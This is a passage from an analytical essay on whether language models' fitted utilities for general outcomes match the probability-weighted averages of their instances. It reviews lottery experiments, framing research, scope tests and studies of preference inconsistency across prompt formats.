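| −1 | 84% | 58% | 67% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 16% | 42% | 33% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 8% | 9% |

With averaging, the probability of choosing the general outcome falls steeply around the point where the rival's utility is 0. With imagining, it levels off near 50 percent when the rival's utility is between those of the two instances, because the choice there depends almost entirely on which instance the model imagines.

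The last column shows why the Thurstonian model can miss this plateau. The model can give the general outcome its own large standard deviation, and a single bell curve with the same mean and overall spread as the two imagined instances comes fairly close to their choice shares. Against the rival at 1, the curve predicts 33 percent instead of 42, which with twenty answers per pair means six or seven choices instead of eight. A researcher would need about a hundred answers to separate the two figures by two standard errors, although with open-weight models one can read the probability of each letter directly instead of sampling.

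In this symmetrical example, both mechanisms give the general outcome a mean of 0, which equals its expected utility, so the implicit-lottery error would be zero either way. The means differ when the bad instances are rare and severe, or the good ones rare and excellent. Suppose an instance with utility 1 has a probability of 0.8 and an instance with utility −4 has a probability of 0.2. The expected utility is still 0, but a model that imagines one instance would choose the general outcome half the time over a rival with a utility of about 0.68. Lotteries like this are much more useful for distinguishing the mechanisms than an election with several similar candidates, for which both predict almost the same choices.

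A model that answers immediately with one letter can't literally imagine a fresh instance each time. It computes the probabilities of "A" and "B" from the prompt, and the same prompt gives the same probabilities, apart from small numerical variations. To reproduce the mixture of instances, it would have to give "A" a probability that reflects how many of them beat the rival. A reasoning model, which writes intermediate text before it answers, could literally imagine instances. It might consider a bruise in one run and a death in the next.

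Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that read a quantity off a model's internal activations, to predict each outcome's mean and standard deviation when the model processed that outcome alone. The probes were close to chance for Llama 3.2 1B, but for the larger models their accuracy approached that of the ordinary fit. This suggests that large models represent something like a utility for a description even without a competing outcome, which fits averaging more easily than a mixture that depends on the competing outcome. But the represented value could equally be the utility of a typical instance rather than an average. A more direct test would compare the probe's reading for a general outcome with the weighted average of its readings for the instances.

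### Reasoning models and known odds

All the models in the lottery experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and the prompt restricted their answers to a single letter. The strongest models already scored near 90 percent on MMLU, which leaves little room to use that exam to extend the trend to newer models.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models that can reason before they answer. They tested four axioms that together guarantee an expected-utility representation for explicit lotteries, but didn't repeat the implicit-lottery experiment. Completeness requires a preference or indifference between any two options, and transitivity rules out cycles. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same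 proportion, doesn't change which is preferred.

The score was the share of decisions that complied with the axioms. Across several families and sizes, models scored consistently higher with reasoning. Tak and colleagues conclude that models often violate even basic requirements without reasoning, and they limited their later estimates of utility to reasoning models. In *Utility Engineering*, by contrast, the larger models had few preference cycles despite answering immediately. The results don't contradict each other, because the tests and models differ, but coherence in one set of choices evidently doesn't guarantee coherence in another.

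Tak and colleagues then studied Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, in more detail by having it choose between a certain sum of money and a stated chance of a larger one. With reasoning enabled, the model switched from the certain sum to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected payout became larger. Its choices implied that it weighted payouts by nearly the stated probabilities and that its utility for money was close to linear.

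This is good evidence that a reasoning model can act on an expectation, but a model can calculate expected money without using any utilities. The difference matters when utility isn't linear. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of many goods, such as numbers of lives saved, grow with the logarithm of the quantity. If money followed the same curve, an equal chance of $100 and $10,000 would be worth as much as a certain $1,000, although its expected payout is $5,050. A model that values the gamble at $5,050 has computed the expected payout, and it would fail the averaging condition on that logarithmic scale. A model can't do a similar calculation for "a person is harmed", because bruises and deaths have no common unit to add up.

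The result most relevant to implicit lotteries comes from gambles with unknown odds. Qwen3-4B chose between two gambles with the same prize, one with a known 50% chance of winning and one with an unknown chance. An averaging agent with no reason to expect better or worse than even odds would be indifferent, but the model strongly preferred the known chance, an *ambiguity aversion* that Tak and colleagues describe as nearly complete.

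If ambiguity aversion extends to general outcomes, their fitted utilities will fall below the averages of their instances, because a general outcome always leaves the odds unstated. The mean absolute error can't show this because it ignores the direction of each gap, but the mean signed error would. A model that prefers a known 50% chance of winning to a single gamble with unknown odds may still be averaging, if it believes the unknown chance is below one half. A second gamble that pays out exactly when the first one loses can test that explanation. A model that thinks the first has less than an even chance must think the second has more, and should prefer it to the known 50%. If the model rejects both unknown gambles in favour of the known one, no single set of probabilities makes its choices consistent with averaging.

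## The view that models respond to the description and not to what it covers

A model could assign a utility to "a person is harmed" without considering which harms are likely. It might respond to the most typical injury, to the worst one, or to the unpleasant tone of the word "harmed". On this view, the model treats a general outcome and its instances as separate pieces of text. If their utilities match, as Mazeika and colleagues reported for implicit lotteries, it is because a shortcut happened to give about the right answer.

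### What each rule predicts

The *typical-case rule* gives a general outcome the utility of its most probable instance, and the *worst-case rule* gives it the utility of its worst instance. The *equal-weight rule* averages the utilities of the instances without weighting them by probability. In the harm example, that average is (−1 − 4 − 20) / 3, or about −8.33.

Any fitted utility within range is the correct average for some set of weights, so a single one can't show which rule a model follows. Changing the setting helps, because this changes the probabilities. Suppose that bruises, broken arms and deaths make up 85, 14 and 1 percent of the harm in a playground, and 30, 30 and 40 percent of the harm in a war zone. If each injury is equally bad everywhere, the rules predict these utilities:

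| Rule | A person is harmed | A person is harmed in a playground | A person is harmed in a war zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical case | −1 | −1 | −20 |
| Worst case | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Equal weights | −8.33 | −8.33 | −8.33 |
| Expectation | −2.7 | −1.61 | −9.5 |

Under the worst-case and equal-weight rules, the utility does not depend on the setting. Under the typical-case rule, it stays the same until death becomes the most common instance, and then it drops by 19 points at once.

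Tone is harder to test, because it doesn't predict a number that a researcher could calculate from the instances. The words "war zone" are grim, so a model that responds to tone would also rate harm there as worse. But it should then rate "a person in a war zone gets a bruise" as worse too, whereas a change in probabilities affects only the general sentence. A researcher can also test for an effect of wording by rephrasing the outcome. "A person is harmed" and "a person comes to harm" cover the same cases, so a large gap between their utilities would be hard to explain by anything except the wording.

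The odds-product test can expose some of these shortcuts even if the researcher doesn't know the weights. In the weather example, rainy, cloudy and sunny have utilities of 0, 1 and 3. A model that always put 90 percent of the weight on the likelier of two instances would value "rainy or cloudy" at 0.1, "cloudy or sunny" at 1.2 and "rainy or sunny" at 0.3. All three values are in range. But the first two imply that rain is 9 × 9 = 81 times as likely as sun, while the third implies that it is 9 times as likely, so the product of the odds is 9 instead of 1. A model that put 90 percent of the weight on the worse instance would give the same values here, because the worse weather is also the likelier in each pair. Equal weighting passes the test, as noted earlier, so detecting it takes a different kind of test.

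### How people value wholes and parts

People often respond to descriptions as one would expect from these rules. Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, probability distortions, and insurance decisions*, found that changes in wording led consumers to make hypothetical insurance choices that violated basic laws of probability and value. In the best-known case, people would pay more to insure a flight against terrorism than against a crash from any cause. Hogarth (2002), in *Insurance and safety after September 11, 2001*, attributes results like this to how easily people can imagine an event. A specific description makes the event easier to picture, so people judge it as riskier.

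This is a mistake if both policies pay the same amount. If terrorists cause one fatal crash in five, the narrower policy pays out a fifth as often and should be worth about a fifth as much. Even if terrorists caused nearly all fatal crashes, the narrower policy could not be worth more than the broader one.

Wording can matter even when the probability is stated. Hogarth describes an experiment in which forensic psychologists had to decide whether to discharge a patient from a mental hospital. Forty-one percent refused when they read that 20 out of 100 similar patients had relapsed into their earlier behaviour, compared with 21 percent when they read that the chance of relapse was 20 percent. The figures are equivalent, but "20 out of 100" may prompt a reader to picture twenty people.

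*Unpacking* means replacing a general description with a list of its instances. Van Boven and Epley (2003), in *The unpacking effect in evaluative judgments*, studied its influence on evaluations. They asked, for example, how severely an oil refinery should be punished, and found that evaluations became more extreme when a description spelled out what it covered. (In judgments of probability, unpacking often makes an event seem likelier, although Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found that it can also do the opposite.)

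A researcher could run an unpacking test on a language model by comparing "a person is harmed" with "a person gets a bruise, breaks an arm or dies". If the three instances cover every possibility, both sentences describe the same event, and an averaging model should value them equally. A model that responds to what the text mentions should rate the list as much worse, because it contains the word "dies". A worse rating wouldn't be conclusive, though, because a reader could reasonably take the mention of death as a hint that death is a serious possibility, and a model that gave death more weight for that reason would still be averaging.

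### Sums and averages

Most of the human experiments concern wholes whose parts can add up. A refinery can cause several diseases at once, and a policy against all crashes covers terrorism as well as engine failure. The value of such a whole is the sum of the values of its parts, or close to it, so the whole can't be worth less than a valuable part. But only one instance of a general outcome occurs, so the general outcome may well be better than one instance and worse than another. It is therefore not an error to think that dying in a terrorist attack is worse than dying in a crash of unspecified cause, though it is an error to pay more for a policy that covers only terrorism than for one that covers all crashes.

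The best evidence that people confuse adding with averaging comes from studies of gifts and products. *Too much information* (2012) summarises work by Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz, who found that consumers often value a large item packaged with a small one less than the large item alone. They call this the presenter's paradox and explain it by saying that people average the values of the items. If the large item is worth 10 and the small one 2, the package should be worth about 12, but someone who averages will rate it nearer 6. The paradox also appeared with bundles of music, hotel advertisements and scholarships, among other things.

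Christopher Hsee's dinner sets follow the same pattern. According to the encyclopedia entry *less is better effect*, one set had 24 intact pieces, and the other had 31 intact pieces and 9 broken ones. People who saw only one set would pay more for the smaller, but people who saw both would pay more for the larger. People seem to judge a set with broken pieces by the quality of a typical piece when they see it alone, and to consider the total only when a comparison draws attention to it. A forced choice also compares two outcomes, but "a person is harmed" might be paired with a kayak or a carbon tax, which wouldn't draw attention to the range of injuries.

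People who average the values of items in a bundle are misapplying an operation that is roughly right for a general outcome. But the items in a bundle have no probabilities, so these experiments can't show whether people would weight the instances of a general outcome by how likely they are. They do show that the value people give a whole can depend on their overall impression of it. *Monetary and affective judgments of consumer goods* (2014) similarly reports that participants gave higher valuations when they evaluated two attractive items separately than when they evaluated the pair as a unit, both for gifts to a friend and for insurance on things they already owned.

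### Splitting one event into two

Explicit lotteries are a closer parallel because their correct value is an average. Splitting a 5% chance of a prize into two 2.5% chances of almost identical prizes hardly changes a lottery's expected utility. But *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (Dong and Mononen, 2026) cites a growing experimental literature in which such splits affect people's choices. It also mentions field evidence that people buy simple two-outcome bets when cheaper and strictly better alternatives are available.

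Their own contribution is a theory of this sensitivity. They value a lottery P by the formula

V(P) = Σ P(x) u(x) − c(P)

in which the sum is the ordinary expected utility and c(P) depends only on how the probability is divided among distinct prizes. Which prizes those are makes no difference to c. In one version, the term depends only on the number of possible prizes. If c is a cost of complexity, dividing a branch can raise it or leave it unchanged, but never lower it.

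The theory concerns money, but the harm example can illustrate it. Suppose that each possible result after the first lowers a lottery's value by 0.3. The explicit lottery over a bruise, a broken arm and a death is then worth −2.7 − 0.6 = −3.3. Dividing the bruises into three kinds with very slightly different utilities gives the lottery five results and lowers its value to about −3.9. The sentence "a person is harmed" lists no branches, so a model that averaged in this way might value it at −2.7. A researcher who compared the sentence with the three-result lottery would find a gap of 0.6, even though the model had weighted every instance correctly.

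The equal-weight rule predicts a change in the other direction. Dividing bruises into three raises the plain average from −8.33 to (−1 − 1 − 1 − 4 − 20) / 5 = −5.4, while dividing deaths into two instead lowers it to −11.25. Splitting the mild instances is therefore a good way to distinguish the two explanations, and it also detects equal weighting, which the odds-product test does not. An averaging model with no penalty for complexity would stay at −2.7 throughout.

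### Tests from the valuation of public goods

Economists who survey people on what they would pay for clean rivers or wildlife have no market price to check the answers against, so they check the answers against each other. In a *scope test*, they check whether people would pay at least as much for a larger good as for a smaller one it contains. In the stricter *adding-up test*, they check whether the amount people would pay for the whole equals what they would pay for one part plus what they would pay for the rest after buying that part. The order matters because the first purchase leaves people with less money and perhaps less need for more of the same good.

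Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, extend this tradition to language models. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI a water-quality survey that Vossler and colleagues had conducted in three American river basins. The models advised a household of four on whether to vote for a clean-up policy that would cost it an annual tax for five years. The tax varied from $20 to $3,000, and each model answered each question ten times. Each policy covered the household's local watershed, a watershed of the same size elsewhere, or the full region, which contains the home and is about 25 times as large as the local watershed.

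The table gives estimated yearly willingness to pay for the local watershed and the region. The models' figures are for a household income of $75,000, close to the average among the people surveyed. "Level 2" and "Level 3" are policies that bring all water up to that level on a scale where 1 is the natural state.

| Policy | People: local | People: region | Claude Sonnet 5: local | Claude Sonnet 5: region | GPT-5.6 Terra: local | GPT-5.6 Terra: region |
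|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level better | $316 | $300 | $1,155 | $1,463 | $1,623 | $2,066 |
| At least Level 2 | $492 | $463 | $1,808 | $1,753 | over $3,000 | over $3,000 |
| At least Level 3 | $217 | $207 | $1,220 | $1,058 | $1,184 | $1,747 |

People would pay about the same for the region as for the watershed inside it, with differences within the margin of error. Sonnet 5's answers show a similar pattern for two of the three policies. Where Terra's estimates fall within the range of taxes, it would pay clearly more for the region, but nowhere near 25 times as much. This needn't be a mistake, since a household may care mainly about water near its home. But it does show that a scope test is a weak requirement, since anyone who valued "a clean-up that includes my area" at a fixed amount would pass.

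Alexander and Kling's main score for willingness to pay was the lowest tax at which fewer than half of the votes were yes. By this score, Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every comparison that could be scored. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the region below the local watershed in five of eight comparisons. At an income of $35,000, Sonnet 4.5's estimated willingness to pay for the Level 3 policy was $1,620 when it covered the watershed and $919 when it covered the region. As in the terrorism result, a specific and personal description seems to have outweighed a broader one. A bias towards yes might also explain part of the pattern, because the order of "Yes" and "No" never changed and, at an income of $75,000, both models voted yes for their own watershed almost regardless of the price.

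The other scope comparison produced almost no failures. A policy that brings all water up to Level 2 achieves everything the Level 3 policy does and more, and only one scored comparison ranked the Level 3 policy higher, by a margin within noise. The models may recognize more easily that one policy contains another when both use the same numbered scale than when one refers to "your watershed" and the other to "the region".

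The survey had no question about what the household would pay for a second area after buying the first, so its data can't be used for an adding-up test. Alexander and Kling propose a broader set of checks for models. The middle column of the table below lists their questions, and the last column applies them to the harm example.

| Concept | Question about a model's answers | Applied to "a person is harmed" |
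|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Does the task pose the question it claims to, or might the model be recalling a benchmark? | Does the model take the sentence to cover deaths as well as bruises? |
| Theoretical validity | Do the answers respond to what should matter and ignore what should not? | Does the utility fall when deaths become more common, and stay put when only the wording changes? |
| Convergent validity | Do different prompts, formats and scoring methods agree? | Do forced choices and numerical ratings put it in the same place? |
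| Criterion validity | Does the model act as its answers suggest? | Does an agent avoid unspecified harm as strongly as its utility implies? |
| Reliability | Are results stable across samples, reruns and model versions? | Does a second fit give the same utility? |
| Incentive compatibility | Does the setup reward telling users what they want to hear? | Does the prompt encourage the model to sound caring? |
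| Consequentiality | Does behaviour change if the model believes the stakes are real? | Does the utility change if the model thinks someone is actually hurt? |

Tests of theoretical validity bear most directly on the dispute, and the averaging condition is one of them. Alexander and Kling caution that a model could pass such a test by applying a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income discounted for distance. This is the description view's point about general outcomes, and the remedy is similar, which is to find cases where the rule of thumb and the full calculation give different results.

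In their convergent tests, letting the model reason before naming a maximum tax in dollars multiplied the answers of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o by 2.8 and 2.3, respectively. A model may value the description when it answers immediately, but work out what the description covers when it has time to reason. This is a reason for caution about quick answers, the only kind used in the experiments in *Utility Engineering*.

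### Abstract values and concrete choices

Several studies have compared what models endorse in general terms with what they choose in particular situations. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions, each with several concrete variants. They asked each general question in ten paraphrases and compared how often a model favoured a given principle with how often its concrete choices followed it. The two shares differed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one of the questions about risk, GPT-4.1's preference reversed completely.

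Part of this gap arises because the concrete questions often aren't versions of the general one. In one set, the general question is whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, while a concrete variant has a self-driving car that would have to swerve into two people to save five. A model can answer yes to the first and no to the second without contradicting itself. Another general question is whether *people* put looks before money when choosing partners, but the concrete version has the model play Peter, who earns $80,000, and pick a partner for himself.

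Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, used a more uniform set of 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They asked 24 models to rank the values through pairwise choices, and derived a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. They compared the two by rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

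The result depended heavily on which answers the researchers allowed. When models had to pick a side in both tasks, Llama 3.1 405B had a correlation of about 0.2. When it could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons, and they left those answers out of the ranking, the correlation rose to about 0.7. Models gave these neutral answers in 48 to 100 percent of abstract comparisons, so much of each forced ranking rested on preferences the models would not have volunteered. Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well lowered the correlation to zero or below for many models, because too few decisive choices remained.

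The protocol also affected whether more capable models looked more consistent. Across the 16 models with a score on Epoch AI's index of general capability, consistency rose with capability when only the abstract task allowed neutral answers (a rank correlation of 0.58), but there was no such trend when all choices were forced. The claim that larger models come closer to averaging also rests on forced choices, so it would be worth repeating the implicit-lottery experiment with a neutral option such as "depends", which is a sensible response to a description that leaves the important details open.

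In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) examined models' internal activations instead. For each of ten values, such as curiosity and equality, they trained a linear probe to detect the value in abstract passages about it, then applied the probe to stories about concrete events. In six open-weight models with between 3 and 9 billion parameters, each probe responded more strongly to stories about its own value than to stories about the other values. A story need not name its value. One story for curiosity describes children who find a diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it. So the models connect the abstract values to concrete instances of them, which counts against the most extreme form of the description view.

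Zhang and colleagues also strengthened or weakened each value inside the model by shifting its activations along the probe's direction. This changed how the model judged concrete events and which actions it chose, but not how it judged the abstract passages. They suggest that abstract values act as stable anchors, but the selection of cases may explain some of the difference. They had removed the concrete cases about which a model was already nearly certain, whereas models were nearly certain about most of the abstract passages. They also suggest that the abstract passages may lie in a range where steering has hardly any effect.

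All three studies are indirect evidence about general outcomes, because a value word such as "privacy" doesn't describe an event that can happen in several specific ways, each with a probability. There is therefore no average over instances for its utility to match. A dilemma also pits one value against another, so a model that ranks truthfulness above privacy may still choose privacy when the lie is trivial and the secret is serious. A test of averaging could replace the value word with an event, such as "a company leaks a customer's data", and fit utilities for that event and for leaks of an email address, a home address and a medical record.

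### Where the rules come apart

Defenders of the expectation view can accept much of this and reply that shortcuts often give nearly the right number. The difference between the expected utility and the typical case's utility is found by multiplying each other instance's probability by its distance from the typical case, then adding the results. For "a person is harmed", this is 0.25 × 3 + 0.05 × 19 = 1.7 points. On the rescaled version, where utilities run from −3 to 3, the difference is 0.425, which is smaller than some models' average error in the implicit-lottery experiment. If the typical case has 95 percent of the probability and the other instances are only a point away, the difference shrinks to 0.05, which no experiment of this kind would detect.

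A test therefore needs instances that are rare enough for the typical case to dominate the description, but probable and extreme enough to move the average. On a scale from −3 to 3, two instances can differ by at most 6 points, so an instance with a probability of 1 percent can change the expected utility by at most about 0.06. If the fitted utilities have an error of 0.2, the instance needs a probability of at least 3 or 4 percent to change the expected utility by that much, and twice that for a comfortable margin. An asteroid strike, for example, is extreme enough but far too improbable.

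Here are the predictions for the earlier election example, with its three similar candidates, and for two outcomes designed to separate the rules. The rare disaster turns out well (1) with probability 0.85 and terribly (−3) otherwise. The rare windfall reverses the signs, giving −1 with probability 0.85 and 3 otherwise.

| Rule | Election | Rare disaster | Rare windfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical case | 1.2 | 1 | −1 |
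| Worst case | 0.8 | −3 | −1 |
| Equal weights | 1.0 | −1 | 1 |
| Expectation | 1.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

The rules give nearly the same result for the election, but in the other two cases each shortcut differs from the expectation by at least 0.6. The windfall alone can't distinguish the typical case from the worst case, so a test set also needs rare disasters.

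## The view that there is no single utility function to be consistent

The rules compared so far all assume that each instance has a fixed utility, such as −1 for a bruise and −20 for a death, and differ in how they combine these utilities. A more sceptical view rejects that assumption. If a model's valuation of a bruise changes with how the question is asked, or from one answer to the next, there may be no single set of utilities whose average "a person is harmed" could match. A mismatch between fitted utilities might then show only that a researcher had mixed answers from different scales.

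### Asking for the same value in two ways

This is easy to check with money, because different questions can be answered in the same unit. Suppose a user would pay at most $400 for flight A and $550 for flight B, and the tickets cost $300 and $380. The user comes out $100 ahead with A and $170 ahead with B, so B could cost $70 more before the two offers were equally good. So a model that gives those maximum prices should answer "$70" when asked directly how much B's price would have to change to make the user indifferent.

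Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, put both kinds of question to six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They used 300 queries about flights, apartments and hotel rooms, repeated each one 15 times, and included a short description of the user's preferences in every prompt. They then compared the answers to the two kinds of question on 48 pairs of offers per model. The share of pairs where the answers disagreed by more than sampling noise could explain ranged from 41.7 percent for Qwen 3.6 27B to 87.5 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. Each model clearly favoured opposite offers under the two kinds of question in one to six of its 48 pairs.

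Ford and colleagues then looked for the values that best fitted all the answers, letting each item take any value. The typical remaining error was 1.6 to 6.1 percent of the listed price for flights and apartments, but 18.9 to 44.9 percent for hotels. Qwen had the largest hotel error despite having the fewest significant disagreements. Its answers were probably noisier, which makes inconsistency harder to detect.

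Another of their tests used only the direct question. In this test, the gap between offers A and B should equal the gap from A to a third offer plus the gap from that offer to B. The equality failed in 6.2 to 68.8 percent of comparisons, usually by less than in the first test, and the failures rarely reversed the preferred offer. This result is the more relevant one for general outcomes. The averaging condition places a general outcome at a certain point between its instances, which makes sense only if the distances on either side add up to the whole. A Thurstonian fit gives each outcome one mean, so its distances always add up. If the distances in a model's underlying valuations don't add up, the discrepancy can appear only as prediction error.

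The models in this experiment were estimating what someone else would pay, which needn't reflect their own preferences. The test also assumes that each extra dollar spent reduces the user's utility by the same amount, which would be false for someone close to the limit of their budget. And Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, though people's stated willingness to pay is also known to depend on framing.

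### How much depends on the instrument

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, kept the outcomes and models fixed and varied only the instrument, meaning the prompt format that elicits the preference. The 15 outcomes concerned a model's own situation, such as being shut down, doing repetitive work or being subject to human oversight. Eight models faced each outcome in five formats, five times per format:

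- a forced choice, with the wording from *Utility Engineering*
- a prediction of the model's own forthcoming choice
- a direct question about the rate at which one outcome trades against another
- two "intensity ramps", one graded in numbers and one in words, in which the model collects points but one option also brings the outcome, at increasing levels. The score is the level at which the model gives up the points.

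Hung put the scores on a common scale and divided their variance among its sources:

| Source of variation in the scores | Share |
|---|---|
| Ranking of outcomes common to all models and formats | 17.9% |
| A model's own departures from that ranking, stable across formats | 2.7% |
| Changes in the ranking with the format, the same for all models | 29.7% |
| Changes in the ranking with the format, specific to one model | 18.6% |
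| Differences between repeated answers | 31.1% |

The main result compares the 18.6 percent with the 2.7 percent. About 87.6 percent of the variation that distinguishes one model's ranking from another's changes with the format. In 200 simulated studies with no format effect, this share averaged 27.8 percent and was below 36.5 percent in 95 percent of them.

That figure is about differences between models, but the averaging condition is about the scale of a single model, so the common ranking counts too. Leaving out the differences between repeated answers, about 30 percent of the variation, (17.9 + 2.7) / 68.9, is stable across formats. The formats therefore have something in common, but most of what each one measures is specific to that format.

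The agreement is mostly between similar formats. Forced choices correlated with self-predictions at 0.99, and the two ramps correlated with each other at 0.86. But forced choices correlated with the numerical ramp at 0.01 and with the verbal ramp at −0.29. Hung had to write part of the verbal ramp's wording and can't rule out that its scale runs backwards. That could explain the negative correlation, but not the near-zero one with the numerical ramp.

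This is a single-author study from a short research sprint. The variance shares come from only five of the eight models, because Hung dropped Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 3 for giving too many unusable answers. The formats may also measure different things, because giving up points to avoid an outcome requires the model to value the points, while choosing between two outcomes doesn't.

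A defender of the expectation view can accept all this and restrict the claim to one format. If the utilities of "a person is harmed" and its instances all come from forced choices, it doesn't matter that a ramp would have produced different numbers. To undermine the restricted claim, a sceptic has to show that the scale varies within a single format.

### Pooling two consistent sets of preferences

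Suppose a model answers from one set of utilities half the time and from another set the other half. Outcomes a and b are the two equally likely instances of a general outcome C, and x is an unrelated outcome.

| Outcome | Utility when b is the favourite | Utility when a is the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 4 |
| b | 10 | 0 |
| C (a or b, at even odds) | 5 | 2 |
| x | 1 | 1 |

Both sets satisfy the averaging condition, since 5 is halfway between 0 and 10, and 2 is halfway between 4 and 0. But a researcher who asks each question twenty times sees only the pooled answers:

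| Pair | When b is the favourite | When a is the favourite | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a or b | b | a | tie |
| a or C | C | a | tie |
| b or C | b | C | tie |
| a or x | x | a | tie |
| b or x | b | x | tie |
| C or x | C | C | C always wins |

C does better overall than a or b because it is the only one of the three that always beats x. A Thurstonian fit with the same standard deviation for every outcome puts a and b at 0, C at about 0.34 and x at about −0.34 (in units of the standard deviation of a difference between two outcomes). This places C above both of its instances, which violates the range condition, even though every answer came from utilities that satisfy averaging. The violation comes from pooling the choices, which show which outcome won but not by how much. Averaging the utilities themselves would give 2 for a, 5 for b and 3.5 for C, which is consistent.

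*Utility Engineering* fits a separate standard deviation for each outcome, and a utility model of this kind can match the pooled answers almost perfectly. For example, C could have a mean of 1 and x a mean of −1, both with a standard deviation of 0.5, while a and b have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 20. The model then predicts that C is chosen over x 99.8 percent of the time and that every other pair is within about two percentage points of a tie. C still has a higher mean than both instances, but the distributions of a and b are so wide that twenty answers per pair would barely determine their means, so sampling error could easily push one of them above C.

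### Looking for several orderings in real answers

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, searched for this kind of mixture in seven open-weight models. In each of four tasks, each model compared pairs drawn from 50 items. The tasks were to pick the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the more populous of two U.S. cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and with four versions of the prompt.

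Chawla and colleagues first tested whether a single scale with noise could account for the answers. If all outcomes have the same kind of noise, and outcome i usually beats j while j usually beats k, then the rate at which i beats k should be at least the larger of the other two rates. For example, if i beats j 60 percent of the time and j beats k 80 percent of the time, i should beat k at least 80 percent of the time, so a rate of 70 percent would be a shortfall of 10 points. They averaged these shortfalls over all trios of outcomes and compared the result with simulated answers from a single scale.

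The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones for nearly every model and task, even with the prompt and the order held fixed. The typical excess was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas, 1.1 points for Gemma 4 31B on jokes and 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. Some trios formed cycles. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

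Only some of these results count against the fits in *Utility Engineering*. The rule about trios holds if every outcome has the same standard deviation, but it can fail if the standard deviations differ. An outcome with a very wide distribution can have the highest mean and still be preferred in little more than half its comparisons. Cycles are stronger evidence against the fits, because under any Thurstonian model the outcome with the higher mean is preferred more than half the time, and means can't form a cycle.

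The test can also miss a mixture. It takes each trio in order of the items' overall win rates, which in the example is C, then a or b, then x. There is no shortfall in that order. Yet a ties with C, and C always beats x. If the items were on one scale with equal noise, a would also always beat x, but it does so only half the time.

To estimate the number of orderings, Chawla and colleagues fitted a model in which the probability of choosing i over j is

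P(i over j) = Σ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^−(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ))]

The sum runs over up to five orderings. The language model uses ordering k with probability πₖ. It then picks one of the two items with equal chance, with probability αₖ, or otherwise chooses according to the gap between their scores θ in that ordering. The effective number of orderings is 1 if a single ordering has all the weight, and it rises as the weight is spread more evenly.

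It ranged from 1.00 to 4.89 across the 28 combinations of model and task, and was 1.00 in eight of them and 1.11 in a ninth. The highest values are doubtful because the fit allowed at most five orderings and, on artificial data, recovered up to four reliably but did worse with five. The mixture usually predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives. But Chawla and colleagues compared it with single-scale models in which all items have the same noise, so it's unclear how much of the gain would remain against a single-scale model that gives each item its own standard deviation.

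A mixture of several orderings doesn't explain all the irregularities. OLMo 3 7B had one of the largest excess shortfalls, 7.7 points on half-lives, but the fit found only one ordering in that case. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could look like a mixture, and that they have no independent check on the orderings they inferred.

The factual tasks suggest that some of the variation comes from beliefs. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third by population in two orderings with a combined weight of 41 percent, and forty-first in the ordering with the most weight. Unstable beliefs would especially affect general outcomes. A model could always assign −1 to a bruise and −20 to a death, but treat "a person is harmed" sometimes as harm in general and sometimes as harm in a war zone, so that its utility was −2.7 in some answers and −9.5 in others. The model's choices between instances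 would then fit one scale even though its choices involving the general outcome didn't.

### Evidence for a single scale

A single utility scale nevertheless predicts a model's forced choices well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* fitted a scale to each of seven models for each of four kinds of outcome: lives saved (grouped by religion, by nationality or by animal species) and policy proposals. The 28 fits predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average, with a range of 88.9 to 100 percent. A single scale couldn't predict choices this well if the model picked a new ordering at random for each answer.

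A minority ordering could still be present, because held-out accuracy depends only on which option wins more often. Suppose that in the pooled example, b is the favourite in 70 percent of the answers and a in the other 30 percent. Most answers then favour b over C, C over x, and x over a. A single scale that ranks the outcomes in that order predicts the majority choice for all six pairs, so its accuracy is 100 percent even though 30 percent of the answers follow a different ordering.

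The fitted utilities could still fail the averaging condition. If all outcomes share one standard deviation, the fitted utilities are about 0.40 for b, 0.35 for C, −0.35 for x and −0.40 for a. C is so close to b that the model seems to give b a weight of about 93 percent, although it gives a and b equal weight in every answer. With separate standard deviations, C is almost exactly halfway between a and b. So whether the same answers meet the averaging condition depends on which version of the fit is used, even though both versions predict every majority choice.

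The sets in that replication also had no general outcomes whose instances were on the same scale. In the three sets about saving lives, every outcome specifies a particular group and a number, such as 60 giant pandas. None is just that 60 animals are saved, so there is no utility for the general outcome to compare with an average over species. Different kinds of outcome were also fitted separately, each with its own zero and unit, so their utilities can't be averaged together.

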